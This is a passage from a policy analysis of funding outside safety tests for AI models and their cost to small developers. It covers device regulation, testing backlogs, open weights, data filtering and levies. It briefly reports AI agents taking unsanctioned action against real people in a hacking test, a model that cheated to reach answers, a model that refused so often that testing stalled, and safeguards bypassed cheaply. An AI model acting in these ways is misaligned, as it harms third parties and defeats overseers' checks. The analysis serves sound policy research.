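The method compares changes over time. If patents for a reclassified device rose from 8 to 20 a year while patents for a similar device rose from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be 10 patents a year. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. In the decade before reclassification, the reclassified devices and their closest matches followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that reclassification caused the later differences.

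| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and new devices up 140% to more than 300% | Patents up 62% |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA records | Up 72% in patent records |
| Prices of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalizations linked to the device | Possibly up | Down 61% to 71% |

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The 600% increase starts from 0.1 new firms a year, so a typical device type went from one new firm per decade to seven. The 62% rise in patents is not statistically significant with the comparison group Rogers prefers. The price result is based on only 15 device types, and it shrinks by more than half when human experts, instead of an AI model, match devices to procedures.

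Still, the least experienced and smallest firms gained most, as the entry-barrier objection predicts. Rogers ranked firms' experience by how many days of FDA delay they had been through. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the least experienced quarter of firms submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with 50% more for the most experienced quarter. Patenting also grew most among the smallest firms. Size and experience were uncorrelated, which suggests that not knowing how to deal with a regulator is a separate barrier from lack of money. A public scheme that paid for tests but gave no advice would leave that barrier in place.

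The new firms were mostly real newcomers. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after a 2008 reclassification and found only one subsidiary of an existing company. Larger companies bought two of the 20 over the next 13 years, so small device firms seem to depend less on being bought than small drug firms have. Large companies also gained. Rogers links the reclassification of soft contact lenses to a patent worth $930 million and to the rise of ACUVUE, a Johnson & Johnson brand.

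This is better evidence than Thomas's study of drug companies because it compares devices that changed class with devices that did not. However, it shows what happens when a regulator requires less, and a subsidy would not change the requirements. A subsidy could lower the price of a test without losing the evidence the test produces. But Rogers attributes the extra entry mainly to shorter delays and the cheaper financing that follows, so a free test that takes just as long would bring only some of that benefit.

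### Why did safety improve?

Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, which Rogers attributes to liability. A company that had complied with Class II rules could often use that as a defense in court, and it lost the defense when its device moved to Class I. Large companies responded by putting more work into safety, but small ones responded less because a firm with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Safety did not change after a 2015 reclassification in which companies had already lost the defense.

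A small AI developer would have the same weak incentive, since it could never pay for the damage from a major cyberattack. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to buy liability insurance, so that insurers monitor their safety. For AI, this would add to C, the cost of other compliance, and an insurer might demand the same expensive tests the law had waived.

The age of the technology mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once the type is about 30 years old, and that moving it from Class II to Class I does so at about 63 years. By then, firms and regulators know how the device fails. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, dates from 2017. AI develops faster than devices such as contact lenses, so calendar age is a crude measure, but new models' abilities still surprise testers.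 Rogers's results support lighter rules for well-understood models but give little reason to exempt new frontier models.

### What tests tell buyers

A test can also help a small firm by persuading customers to buy. The economists Grennan and Town studied this in a 2020 paper that Rogers cites in support of reviewing high-risk devices before sale. They compared coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, in the United States and the EU, which then required less testing. Doctors can learn about a stent by using it, but their patients bear the risk while they learn.

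An early version of the study, from 2015, estimated that the risk would shut down the market if regulatory tests gave doctors no information. It also estimated that American policy came close to the best possible balance between risk and access. In Europe, more testing before sale could have raised the market's value to its participants by 20%, and monitoring after sale could have raised it by 24%.

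In the entry model, a trusted test would raise V, the expected profit. The small firm expects to lose $1.5 million if it pays for everything itself, but it would enter without any subsidy if a good result raised V by 17%, from $9 million to just over $10.5 million. An unknown startup probably needs a trusted test result more than a well-known company does.

How much this helps depends on what the test measures. A hospital cares whether a stent will harm its patients, and a business cares whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack its AI assistant. But the business has much less reason to pay extra for a model that cannot help a stranger build a weapon. Frontier tests mostly protect third parties, so developers cannot expect customers to cover the cost of testing. This is one of the better arguments for public funding.

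### Europe's shortage of certifiers

In the EU, manufacturers of most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier (usually a private company) that national authorities have approved. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gave these certifiers much more to do. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) explains that it demanded stronger clinical evidence, covered more software and moved many existing products into higher-risk classes. Manufacturers also had to get new certificates for devices they were already selling. Yet fewer notified bodies were available to do this work under the new rules than under the old ones.

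A 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe put the average time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months for medical devices and 17 to 19 months for laboratory tests such as blood tests. Azamatov and colleagues reproduce the survey's medians for each phase. These are the figures for medical devices whose technical files needed a full assessment:

| Phase | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies |
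|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the review to start | 6 months | 3 months |
| Review | 13.7 months | 14.3 months |
| Issuing the certificate | About 4 months | About 4 months |

The phases add up to about 24 months for large companies, more than the reported average, partly because the medians for separate phases do not necessarily sum to the overall figure. Waiting and paperwork take about ten of those months.

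Small companies did not wait longer overall in this sample, though they did in one phase for laboratory tests (8.8 months compared with 5.4). But the survey was voluntary and covered only manufacturers that had a certificate or an application in progress, so it missed any that had given up. An equal wait also hurts a small firm more. A hypothetical startup spending €150,000 a month on staff would spend €3 million during a 20-month wait with nothing to sell, while a large manufacturer could rely on income from its other products.

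Small and medium-sized companies make up about 95% of Europe's medical technology firms. According to Azamatov and colleagues, manufacturers have withdrawn some low-margin devices because new certificates were not worth the expense, and survey evidence shows companies moving first launches out of the EU. Previously, lenient European rules let firms launch there before they did in the United States. The industry has also become more concentrated, but no study separates the effect of the regulation from other causes.

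The number of certifiers is probably not the only problem. Small firms did worst in the review phase, possibly because their files were incomplete or their clinical evidence was thin. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* found that lack of knowledge can keep startups with medical software out of the market. Clear guidance and free advice might fix that, but more certifiers would not. EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, has asked for clearer guidance, more capacity, and lighter burdens on small firms and on hospitals that build their own devices.

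### Deadlines without more testers

The EU first responded by giving manufacturers more time. Makers of the highest-risk existing devices now have until the end of 2027 to get new certificates, and most others have until the end of 2028, provided they applied and signed a contract with a notified body in 2024. AI medical devices will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028, so notified bodies may get extra work just as these applications peak.

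The EU then set deadlines for the certifiers themselves. A regulation published in May 2026, which applies from February 2027, gives them:

- 30 days to review an application and sign a contract
- 120 days to audit the manufacturer's quality system
- 90 days to assess the technical file
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate

That comes to 260 days if the phases run one after another. A certifier can stop the clock while a manufacturer fixes problems, but only a limited number of times in each phase, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU moves to align notified bodies practices under the MDR and IVDR*. NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* notes that a missed deadline is not in itself a reason to refuse a certificate. From 2028, certifiers must also publish their median times and total costs every year, which will make it easier for small firms to compare prices.

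The European Parliament is considering a broader reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 after its own evaluation found certification too complex and costly. The reform would relax the risk classes for some devices, end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates and add a faster route for breakthrough products, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that Parliament would vote in December.

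Neither longer gaps between renewals nor strict deadlines would add certifiers (notified bodies). In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) attributes the backlog to too few notified bodies handling too many complex applications. Longer gaps would reduce the number of applications, but certifiers can't meet deadlines without enough staff. Strict deadlines might also lead them to turn away difficult or inexperienced customers, who are often small.

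### A wait can cost more than the test

The same thing could happen if a government made outside testing of AI models compulsory before enough testers existed. Suppose that a law takes effect when 60 models are already on the market, that developers release 40 new ones a year, and that qualified testers can handle 50 a year. If all 60 existing models need a test at once, a new model behind them in line waits more than 14 months. The backlog then shrinks by only ten models a year, so it takes six years to clear. With capacity for 100 tests a year, it would clear in one year. If the law covered only new models, 50 tests a year would be enough, but dangerous models already on the market would go untested.

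A wait that long could hurt a small developer more than the bill for testing. Suppose the small firm in the entry model expects to earn its $9 million evenly over 18 months, after which newer models replace its product. Each month of waiting would then cost it $0.5 million. With the subsidy, the firm expects to gain $1.05 million by entering, but a wait of about two months would erase that gain. Even if every test were free, the firm would stay out if it expected to wait more than four months, and Europe's device makers wait about 20 months.

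Skilled testers are already scarce in AI, as METR found with biology trials, and training more takes time. A government that wants compulsory testing would therefore have to fund testers well before the requirement begins. It could also phase in the requirement by subject. Hacking tests could become compulsory first because they are mostly automated. Biology tests that need volunteers and laboratories could follow once enough people can run them, but until then the public would be relying on developers' own tests for some of the most serious risks.

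## Which costs remain when the test itself is free?

More testers would shorten the queue, but a developer can still fail the test. In addition to B + R and the cost of waiting, a developer that fails faces the cost of whatever it must spend or give up before it can release the model. A subsidy that covers only the test does not cover this additional cost.

Let p be the chance that a model fails and L the cost that follows. The firm now enters if

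V > D + B + R + C + pL

If the first test is free, the small firm in the entry model expects to gain $2 million before subtracting pL, the chance of failure times the loss it causes. If its model fails, four engineers spend three months improving the safeguards, which costs $350,000 at IFP's staff rate. The three-month delay costs another $1.5 million, and a retest at full price costs $1.5 million more. L is then $3.35 million, and the firm should start the project only if p is below 60%. If the retest is also free, L falls to $1.85 million, and the firm would start even if it were sure to fail once. A public scheme should therefore pay for at least one retest.

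Some failures can't be fixed. If the firm could never release the model, it would lose the $9 million it expected to earn, and it should start only if p is below 22%.

### What follows a bad result

Developers rarely publish what they spend after a bad result, so the dollar figures in this table come from the entry model and the testing costs estimated earlier.

| Consequence | Cost | How it varies with the size of the firm |
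|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards | $350,000 for the team above | Similar for any firm, but a large one may already have the staff and software |
| Retesting | $0.5 million to $1.5 million | The same for any firm |
| Delay | $0.5 million a month for the small firm, $50 million for the large one | Grows with expected sales |
| Restricted release | Checking customers, and losing those who don't qualify | Checking costs less per customer in a large firm |
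| Securing the model against theft | Security staff, equipment and outside checks | Mostly fixed |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers, insurance, fines and damages | Legal advice is mostly fixed, but a firm cannot pay more damages than it owns |

Delay doesn't fit premise 3 of the entry-barrier objection, because it costs more for a firm that expects to sell more. A month's delay costs each of the two invented firms a sixth of its margin, V − D. That is $0.5 million of the small firm's $3 million and $50 million of the large firm's $300 million. But the large firm has income from other products during the delay, while the small one has to find cash for salaries.

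Security matters much more after a test finds that a model is dangerous, since stealing a harmless model mainly hurts its owner. Security is also hard to get right. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It has since tightened its testing environment and says that work remains. A startup with five employees is unlikely to do better than a government institute with £66 million a year.

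Testing can also add legal exposure, because a developer that releases a model after a bad result can't tell a court that it didn't know about the problem. Any fine would take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 5% of yearly revenue for a firm with $20 million and 0.02% for a firm with $5 billion, although California's law exempts firms as small as the first.

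### Why open weights are different

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still respond to danger after release. As Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, it can block requests, ban customers, and change its safeguards as new risks emerge. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options, because nobody can recall the files, users can modify them, and filters on the developer's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere.

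*Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, argues that suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge is plausible only where users must access the model through an interface the developer monitors. CAISI gives the same warning in its GLM-5.2 report.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI did get refusals from GLM-5.2, but mostly to openly malicious requests. Better refusals would have protected people who used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, but not the victims of someone who had downloaded it.

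An open-weight developer has few options after a bad result. It can retrain the model without the dangerous ability, keep the weights private, or publish them anyway. If it keeps them private, it has to operate like an ordinary AI company, running servers, checking customers and guarding the weights. A startup might manage that, but a volunteer project would have to raise money to do it.

### What two weeks did for GLM-5.3

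Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work after announcing the model on August 14. Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

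The two-week delay in releasing the weights probably cost Z.ai little. It kept selling access to the model during that time, on subscriptions of $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if it had lost every sale in those two weeks, it would have lost only about $4 million, based on its 2025 revenue. A small developer with no hosted version would have had nothing to sell during the delay.

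It is much harder to say what the delay achieved. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article on the release, concludes that outsiders cannot judge, and the model card gives scores for ability but none for safeguards. Z.ai announced the weights on August 28, though noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files to August 25. The independent results came later:

- CAISI published its assessment on September 17.
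- Fasano and colleagues followed on September 29, and added that the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards had failed against their own company's Claude models.
- Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported the security firm Irregular's tests the same day.

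By September 2, users had downloaded the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. The model card later listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

A public tester with access from August 14 could have made better use of the two weeks by testing the safeguards while Z.ai still had time to act on the result. It could not have completed a full assessment, since CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2.

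### What does a test of open weights have to cover?

GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's modified version of GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and the model card attributes every improvement to further training. GLM-5.2's license lets anyone modify it, so another well-funded group could have attempted the same thing. CAISI's July report was therefore a fair account of GLM-5.2, but readers could not learn from it what somebody might turn the model into by August.

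A test of open weights has to cover the models users could make from them as well as the one the developer publishes. Testers should measure the model without refusals and after further training, as OpenAI's framework recommends. They also need to give it good tools. The Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it act on its own. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face wants audits to look at the whole system, including an agent's permissions. A tester can examine that system in a hosted product, but with open weights other people will build it later, so the tester has to assume that they will build it well.

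This makes R higher for an open-weight model than for a closed one, and no tester can try every modification. A pass or fail result would not show how hard the tester tried. A result stated in dollars would be more useful, such as "an outsider could restore this ability for less than $100" or "specialists spent $50,000 and did not succeed".

### Removing the ability before training

One study of data filtering has already produced such a price. In data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that developers of open biological models rely on this method.

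Earlier results with text models were encouraging. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Anthropic without material on weapons of mass destruction. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, and it left useful abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtered models also resisted long attempts to teach them the biology that had been removed. Stephen Casper of AISI told the University of Oxford (2025) that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI".

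In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere published a less hopeful study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data. They then compared how well the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effect of a mutation, and tell which parts of a protein touch.

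The filter worked well at first. Larger models are normally better at predicting mutations, but on viral proteins, growing to the largest size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The filter could also be fairly narrow. In the second-largest model, removing 0.11% of the data had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing 4.8%, measured by how well the model filled in hidden parts of viral proteins.

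But further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost at most about $80.

Training the largest model took about 5,700 × 10^18 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training data. That costs roughly $19,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. A developer that retrained the model with a filter after a failed test would spend over 200 times as much as a user would need to undo the filter.

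The study's 3-billion-parameter model is small compared with chatbots, and the cost of restoring performance rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle in much larger models. The $80 excludes the work of finding suitable data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be in other fields. Maiwald and colleagues also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and trained each model only once.

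Their result is more compatible with *Deep Ignorance* than it seems. Filtering holds up far better than safeguards that developers add after training, but it can still be cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing it in the text models of *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had the right data.

The timing of the test matters a lot for small developers because filtering data before training costs little, but if a model fails a test after training, they have to pay to train it again. The cost of filters can be shared, like that of an evaluation suite, so a public body could publish filters for every developer to use. It could also review a developer's plans for its training data before the developer buys computing power.

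Maiwald and colleagues conclude that society may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because the models needed examples from a family of viruses to perform well on that family. Controlling access to models could be harder. AISI has also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools would be less effective.

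### Who is responsible for later versions?

If somebody modifies an open-weight model and someone else uses it to cause harm, the law could hold any of several parties responsible. The original developer released the weights, which nobody can reverse, but cannot foresee every modification. The modifier knows what changed, but may be anonymous or have no money. Under the EU's guidelines, the modifier takes on a developer's duties only after using a third of the computing power that trained the original model, which few will do. A company that hosts the modified version is easier to find and can still block requests or cut off customers.

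Under Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3, companies that offer the model to others as a service and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. KIberblick notes that this affects only the giant cloud companies. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs the model privately don't need the review, and criminals will ignore the license.

Dividing responsibility by the cost of the change would be more sensible. The original developer could be responsible for any dangerous ability that an outsider can bring out for less than, say, $10,000. Anyone who modifies the model would be responsible for abilities that cost more than that to add, and hosts would be responsible for whatever runs on their servers. Under this rule, the developer of a filtered protein model could not count the filter as a safeguard, because it costs $80 to undo. A company that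 spent millions turning GLM-5.2 into something like GLM-5.3 would be responsible for any dangerous abilities it added.

A small developer could not bear that responsibility if it had to guess what $10,000 of further training might do. It would need a test to find out, and it could use a good result as its defense in court. That would give open-weight projects a reason to want the free test, even though they also have reason to fear it.

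### A route to open release, or a ban?

Supporters of free testing think it can make open release safer and easier to defend. Most open models are well behind the frontier and would pass. A project with a good result could publish with more confidence, and the government would have less reason to restrict open models in general. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for example, argues from Kimi K3's modest results in the joint British and American test that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

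Opponents worry that even a free test would eventually amount to a ban on capable open models. Testers must ignore safeguards when they assess open weights, so a capable model would fail because of its capabilities, and its developer could do almost nothing to fix it. A closed model with the same abilities could pass once its owner added filters to its servers, so only the closed model would reach the market, even though the test was free for both. As open models improve, more of them would fail each year.

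The best reply from supporters of testing is that regulators could compare a new model with those people can already download. A startup's model that scores 50% on ExploitBench adds little danger when people can already download GLM-5.3, which scores 54.4%, so the startup should be free to publish it. Only models much more dangerous than existing open ones would fail. But one careless release would then lower the standard for everybody.

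Opponents of a national rule can answer that it would not keep even the most capable models away from criminals. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities, and he questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Defenders need open models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models had refused to analyze some of the malicious code.

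OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it gains if governments agree with him, but he could still be right about hacking. The case for caution is stronger in biology, because a defender can use an open model to find and fix a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

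For models ahead of the existing open ones, I think the opponents are right that a free test would work as a ban, at least until someone invents a safeguard that costs more than $80 to undo. But the ban would not have to be permanent. AISI found that the best open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator could let developers publish an open model six months after the first closed model with equal hacking ability, which would give defenders time to fix their software. At the current gap, most open developers would wait no more than two months. The small firm in the entry model would lose up to $1 million of its $2 million gain and would still enter. If the gap closed completely, waiting the full six months would cost the firm $3 million, so it would stay out.

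## Who should pay, who is tested first and who judges the result?

AI companies now do most frontier testing themselves and usually choose who does the rest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly two per card by outsiders. The same few outsiders appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help test.

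The study counts a quick benchmark the same as a month-long trial, so it doesn't show how much of the testing effort is internal. It also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose.

A startup would struggle to hire any of these outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety tests of frontier AI, more than 100 of them at AISI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money. AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has raised $7.5 million, partly from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder. That is less than a tenth of the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the US government's testing center.

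A tester that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Changing who pays would remove that incentive, but a tester would still need the developer's cooperation to see its next model. Once an open-weight developer has made a model's weights public, testers can examine that model without the developer's cooperation.

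### Four ways to pay

| Method | Path of the money | Small developer | Large developer | Tester's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers to the treasury to a safety institute | Pays nothing extra | Pays nothing extra | Safe from developers, exposed to politicians |
| Levy scaled to revenue | Developers to a public agency to testers | Pays nothing if its revenue is below an exemption | Pays most of the bill | Good if the law sets the rate and developers can't pick the tester |
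| Vouchers | Taxpayers to a small developer to an accredited tester | Pays the rest of the fee | Pays the full price | Weak, because the developer picks the tester |
| Pooled fund | AI companies to a nonprofit to testers | Pays nothing, but may not qualify for a test | Contributes voluntarily | Good until a large contributor threatens to leave |

**General taxation** is the simplest way to pay, and $84 million is only about 25 cents per American. The government already runs a free NIST program, opened in July 2026, that tests volunteers' models on hidden data, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). But its first three tasks involve analyzing images, and none is a frontier test.

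The drawback is dependence on politicians, who can cut the budget or disrupt the leadership, as happened at the US government's testing center. Congress is also unlikely to pay civil servants what good AI engineers earn. Mark Thomas (2026), who proposes an industry-funded regulator in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts that at roughly $1 million a year, nearly three times IFP's figure for a government employee. Paying that much to the 109 people who would write and run tests at IFP's center would raise its budget from $84 million to about $155 million.

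**Vouchers** direct the money to the firms that need it. Paying 90% of a $500,000 test for 20 small developers would cost $9 million a year. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient accredited tester. And while testers are scarce, extra money may raise their fees more than it increases the number of tests, so vouchers would work better once more testers exist. Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check products against them, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A state could add vouchers to a program like that.

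**A pooled fund** would take money from AI companies but choose the testers itself. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. Two companies paying $50 million each would more than cover IFP's $84 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate testers so that none spent too long with one company. The weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a company that disliked its results could stop paying. Contributors might also object to funding tests for their smaller rivals.

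### A levy worked through

Under a levy, AI developers could not choose to stop paying. Suppose Congress wants to raise $84 million a year from them and exempts the first $500 million of each firm's AI revenue. The example below uses the two firms from the entry model and three others, all with invented revenues.

| Firm | AI revenue, $ million | Revenue above the exemption, $ million | Levy, $ million | Levy as a share of revenue |
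|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant A | 40,000 | 39,500 | 51.8 | 0.13% |
| Giant B | 20,000 | 19,500 | 25.6 | 0.13% |
| Large firm | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5.9 | 0.12% |
| Medium firm | 1,000 | 500 | 0.7 | 0.07% |
| Small firm | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **66,020** | **64,000** | **84** | |

The rate is $84 million divided by $64 billion, or about 0.131%. If the five firms split the bill equally instead, each would pay $16.8 million, which is 84% of the small firm's revenue.

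The large firm pays a $5.9 million levy but no longer spends $3.5 million on building and running tests. Its expected gain from entering falls from $295.5 million to $293.1 million, so it still enters. Because the levy applies only to revenue above the $500 million exemption, a firm with $501 million in revenue owes about $1,300. If the levy applied to all of a firm's revenue once it exceeded the exemption, the same firm would owe more than $650,000.

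Giant A pays 62% of the total, which gives it influence and leaves the tester short of money if Giant A's revenue collapses. Thomas would instead charge companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to every customer. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing (another invented figure), a charge of 0.042% would raise the $84 million. A startup that bought $6 million of computing would pay about $2,500, and a university group that bought $5,000 would pay $2. The charge would also cover foreign models run on American computers. The law would have to count the computing that companies such as Google do on their own machines, or firms with their own data centers would escape the charge.

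Any testing body that can levy its own tax needs a limit on its budget. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the US board that oversees company auditors can tax every listed company and has "a virtually unlimited budget with minimal oversight". Thomas's proposal would set upper and lower limits in law and require a government supervisor to approve the budget.

A compulsory levy with an exemption is the best of the four for small developers. It would take time to legislate and collect, so taxpayers would probably have to pay for the first few years.

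### Who picks the tester?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new auditing firms get started.

Under the original U.S. House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by contrast, a developer hires its own auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor could still earn most of its income from one client. The bill would also require organizations that verify the largest developers to get a license and disclose their funding, and a congressional watchdog would report on their independence every year, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

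The clearinghouse would help small developers more, because they often can't tell a good tester from a bad one. It could also stop auditors from turning away small clients in favor of rich ones. A flat fee would recreate the entry barrier, so the fee should rise with revenue. Joining is optional, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

Assignment also works only if there are several qualified testers. Many specialize, as SecureBio does in biology. If only one or two can run a particular test, the clearinghouse has little choice and can't rotate them.

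The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so a president could press it to assign a friendly auditor. Drawing the auditor at random from a published list would make that harder.

### Research centers as assessors

Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers to assess the models. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for government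 sponsors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. However, they might hesitate to contradict the Defense Department because they depend on it.

This plan would improve the review of frontier models but do little for a startup with a weaker model. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a research center for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. This center could run private tests for small developers if its contract required it.

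### Who goes first?

As long as testers are scarce, someone has to decide which models they test first. Suppose a public tester can handle 50 models a year, but large companies submit 45 and small developers submit 20.

- **By arrival:** everyone waits in one line, which grows by 15 models a year. Large companies can also hold places for models they have not finished, unless the tester accepts only finished ones.
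- **By risk:** the tester would probably take the 45 large-company models first, leaving five places for 20 small developers.
- **With reserved places:** if small developers get ten places, half of them are tested that year, but five large-company models that may be more dangerous have to wait.

A cheap screening test would help more than any of these. If one in 20 small developers' models fails the screen, as in the earlier example, only one of the 20 needs a full test, so the total falls to 46 and no model has to wait in line. The tester could then take the remaining models in order of risk, with open-weight models ahead of similar closed ones. It should still reserve a few places for small developers, since a screen can miss a specialized model and the number of large-company models may grow.

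Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers now choose models partly by expected risk and partly by how much they can learn from testing them. The second criterion makes sense for researchers, but it counts against a startup with an ordinary model.

### What should happen at the deadline?

A release deadline protects small firms from a slow tester only if it is short. Under the June order, the government asks for up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the entry model, a 30-day wait would cut the small firm's subsidized gain from $1.05 million to about $0.55 million, and a 90-day wait would turn it into a loss of $0.45 million.

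Thirty days should be enough for many tests. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and developers often give outside testers less time than that. In Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the time allowed before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers design new tests and fix faulty ones, but it also takes up more of the developer's staff time. A five-person startup that assigned one employee to help the testers for four weeks would spend about $27,000 at IFP's staff rate and lose a fifth of its workforce for that time.

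The time limit should start only when the developer has given the testers everything they need. Otherwise, a developer could delay access until the deadline had nearly passed.

For a closed model, the government could allow the release at the deadline and finish the test afterwards. The original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the department made a new finding.

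Suspension would come too late for open weights, because people would already have copies. If a model passed the screen, its developer should be free to publish the weights at the deadline. If it failed, the developer could offer the model through a monitored service while the tester finished. A volunteer project that couldn't run such a service would have to wait, so the tester should test its model first.

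### One test for several countries

A small developer that sells in three countries could face three sets of tests. If each set cost $500,000 and two of the countries accepted the third's result, the developer would save $1 million. Thomas describes a Google proposal for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

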